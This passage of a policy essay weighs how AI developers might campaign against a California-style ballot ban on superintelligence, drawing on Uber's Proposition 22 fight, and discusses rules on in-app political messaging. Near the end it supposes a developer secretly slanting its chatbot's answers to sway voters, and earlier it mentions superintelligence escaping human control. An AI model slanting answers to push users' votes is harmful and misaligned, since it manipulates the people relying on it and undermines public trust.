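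The greatest difference from 2020 is that a ban on future systems need not take away anything people already use, so developers would have to campaign on what voters might miss. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei gives medical cures as an example and adds that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway. These could be strong arguments, as the Swiss vote of 1998 suggests, but a possible cure is a less immediate benefit than a ride service people already use. Developers could also warn voters about their savings, as the supporters of Proposition 42 did, because a ban would probably lower the value of shares in AI companies and chipmakers, which many people own through their pensions.

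A carelessly drafted ban could let AI developers argue that voters might lose ChatGPT, much as Uber warned that riders might lose its service. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence includes AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A developer could argue that today's chatbots already qualify, and Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, thinks AI has already reached the level that Bloomington wanted to ban. The bill's pause would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes, and leading chatbots passed that level years ago. Supporters of a ban could prevent this argument by exempting every product already on sale.

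Developers would also lack a group like Uber's drivers. Hundreds of thousands of Californians drove for the apps, and voters could sympathise with them. AI researchers are few and well paid, and many are worried. Landemore reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Supporters of a ban would presumably feature people like him in their advertisements. Developers might do better to feature patients, teachers or small firms that rely on AI. Anthropic had 300,000 business customers in late 2025.

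Voters who look for trusted endorsements would find politicians hesitant. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president whether they supported Sanders's demand that AI companies stop building machines humans cannot control, and only one answered directly. In 2020, by contrast, the state Democratic Party and Joe Biden opposed Proposition 22, but it passed anyway. A ban could attract endorsements from scientists and from both ends of the political spectrum, as the Statement did.

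Permitting superintelligence by mistake would also be harder to reverse than banning it by mistake. Proposition 22 is very hard to amend, but Californians could repeal it by another initiative. Voters who banned superintelligence and regretted it could likewise change their minds in two years, but if they permitted it and it escaped human control, no later vote would help. Supporters of a ban could use this argument to great effect, and the unions that opposed Proposition 22 had nothing like it. Amodei's point about other countries partly answers the argument, because it might also be impossible to reverse the effects of a rival state building superintelligence first.

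### Developers who disagree

Uber, Lyft and DoorDash shared the costs of the 2020 campaign and gave voters the same message. AI developers have no common position on superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk said they agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to give independent evaluators lasting access to their systems. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants to take superintelligence and "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence*.

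A developer that supports a slower pace may still oppose a ban. Amodei told CBS News that he did not think completely banning the technology was the right approach and that Anthropic would keep releasing more advanced models if each was properly tested. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction. A strict prohibition could unite the developers against it, since all of them would lose by it. A measure that allowed superintelligence only after outside tests might split them, with Anthropic asking its users to vote Yes and Meta asking for a No vote.

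Opponents could also use AI companies' own warnings against them in the campaign. Amodei has said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Uber's opponents had no comparable statements from its executives about the dangers of ride-hailing. But a company that admits risks may be more believable when it says a particular law goes too far.

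### Whether a campaign would work or backfire

There is a good case that AI developers could win as Uber did. They would have more money and far more users than Uber had, and in a vote on prohibition they would only need voters to reject the measure. Many people who tell pollsters that they oppose superintelligence have probably not thought much about it, and in experiments, conversations with chatbots can change people's opinions on unfamiliar measures. Proposition 22 also passed despite distrust of Uber and Lyft.

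A campaign by AI companies could provoke a backlash, as in Austin in 2016 and after TikTok's appeal to Congress in 2024, when people saw a company's pressure as a reason to resist it. Distrust would matter more in a vote on superintelligence than it did in the vote on Proposition 22, because voters would partly be deciding whether to trust these companies with the technology. A pop-up asking millions of people to let OpenAI proceed would demonstrate the power that opponents were warning about. If one developer were caught slanting its chatbot's answers, voters could lose trust in all of them.

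A backlash seems a greater danger in a vote to permit superintelligence than in a vote to prohibit it, because the developers would be asking for trust from voters who mostly start out opposed. To defeat a prohibition, they would only have to make voters distrust the text of the measure. They could leave much of that to doctors, economists and small businesses and stay in the background, as donors opposing California's billionaire tax did by not using their companies' apps to campaign.

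### What a company may properly tell its users

Some in-app campaigning is legitimate. If a law would end a service or raise its price, users have an interest in knowing before they vote, and the company often knows the likely effects best. TikTok's users would have had reason to complain if they had learned about the bill only when the app disappeared. Newspapers, unions and churches also tell their readers and members how to vote.

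This defence covers accurate information about the service people use, so it fits Uber's warning about prices better than its warning about drivers' jobs. If a ban on superintelligence left existing chatbots alone, an AI company's message against it would mostly concern the company's own plans. The company would still have a right to send the message, but it could not claim to be warning customers about their service.

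### Which tactics a rule could reach

A state could ban messages that users cannot skip, as long as the ban applied to all pop-ups and not only political ones. It could also limit how often the same message appears. These rules would have addressed Uber's "confirm" button and the box urging drivers to vote Yes.

Disclosure rules could also go further than they did in 2020. A state could require companies to file every political message they show in an app, with the dates and the number of accounts that received it. Journalists and opponents could then see whether a developer had told parents and programmers different things. Regulators could require companies to value these messages at the price an outside advertiser would pay for the space, which would show the public how much the company had contributed to the campaign by running them.

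California's labour code already forbids employers to threaten employees' jobs over a vote. This rule would protect AI developers' workers better than it protected Uber's drivers, because people who work for OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco are mostly employees.

Current constitutional law would still let a developer spend without limit, leave out the other side's reply and make doubtful forecasts, such as promising cures that may never arrive. A rule against secretly slanted answers might survive in court, but a regulator would first have to prove that the company intended the slant. No rule could do much about a threat to withdraw service from a state, which was the threat that worked best for Uber and Lyft, because a company is generally free to withdraw and to tell voters so beforehand.
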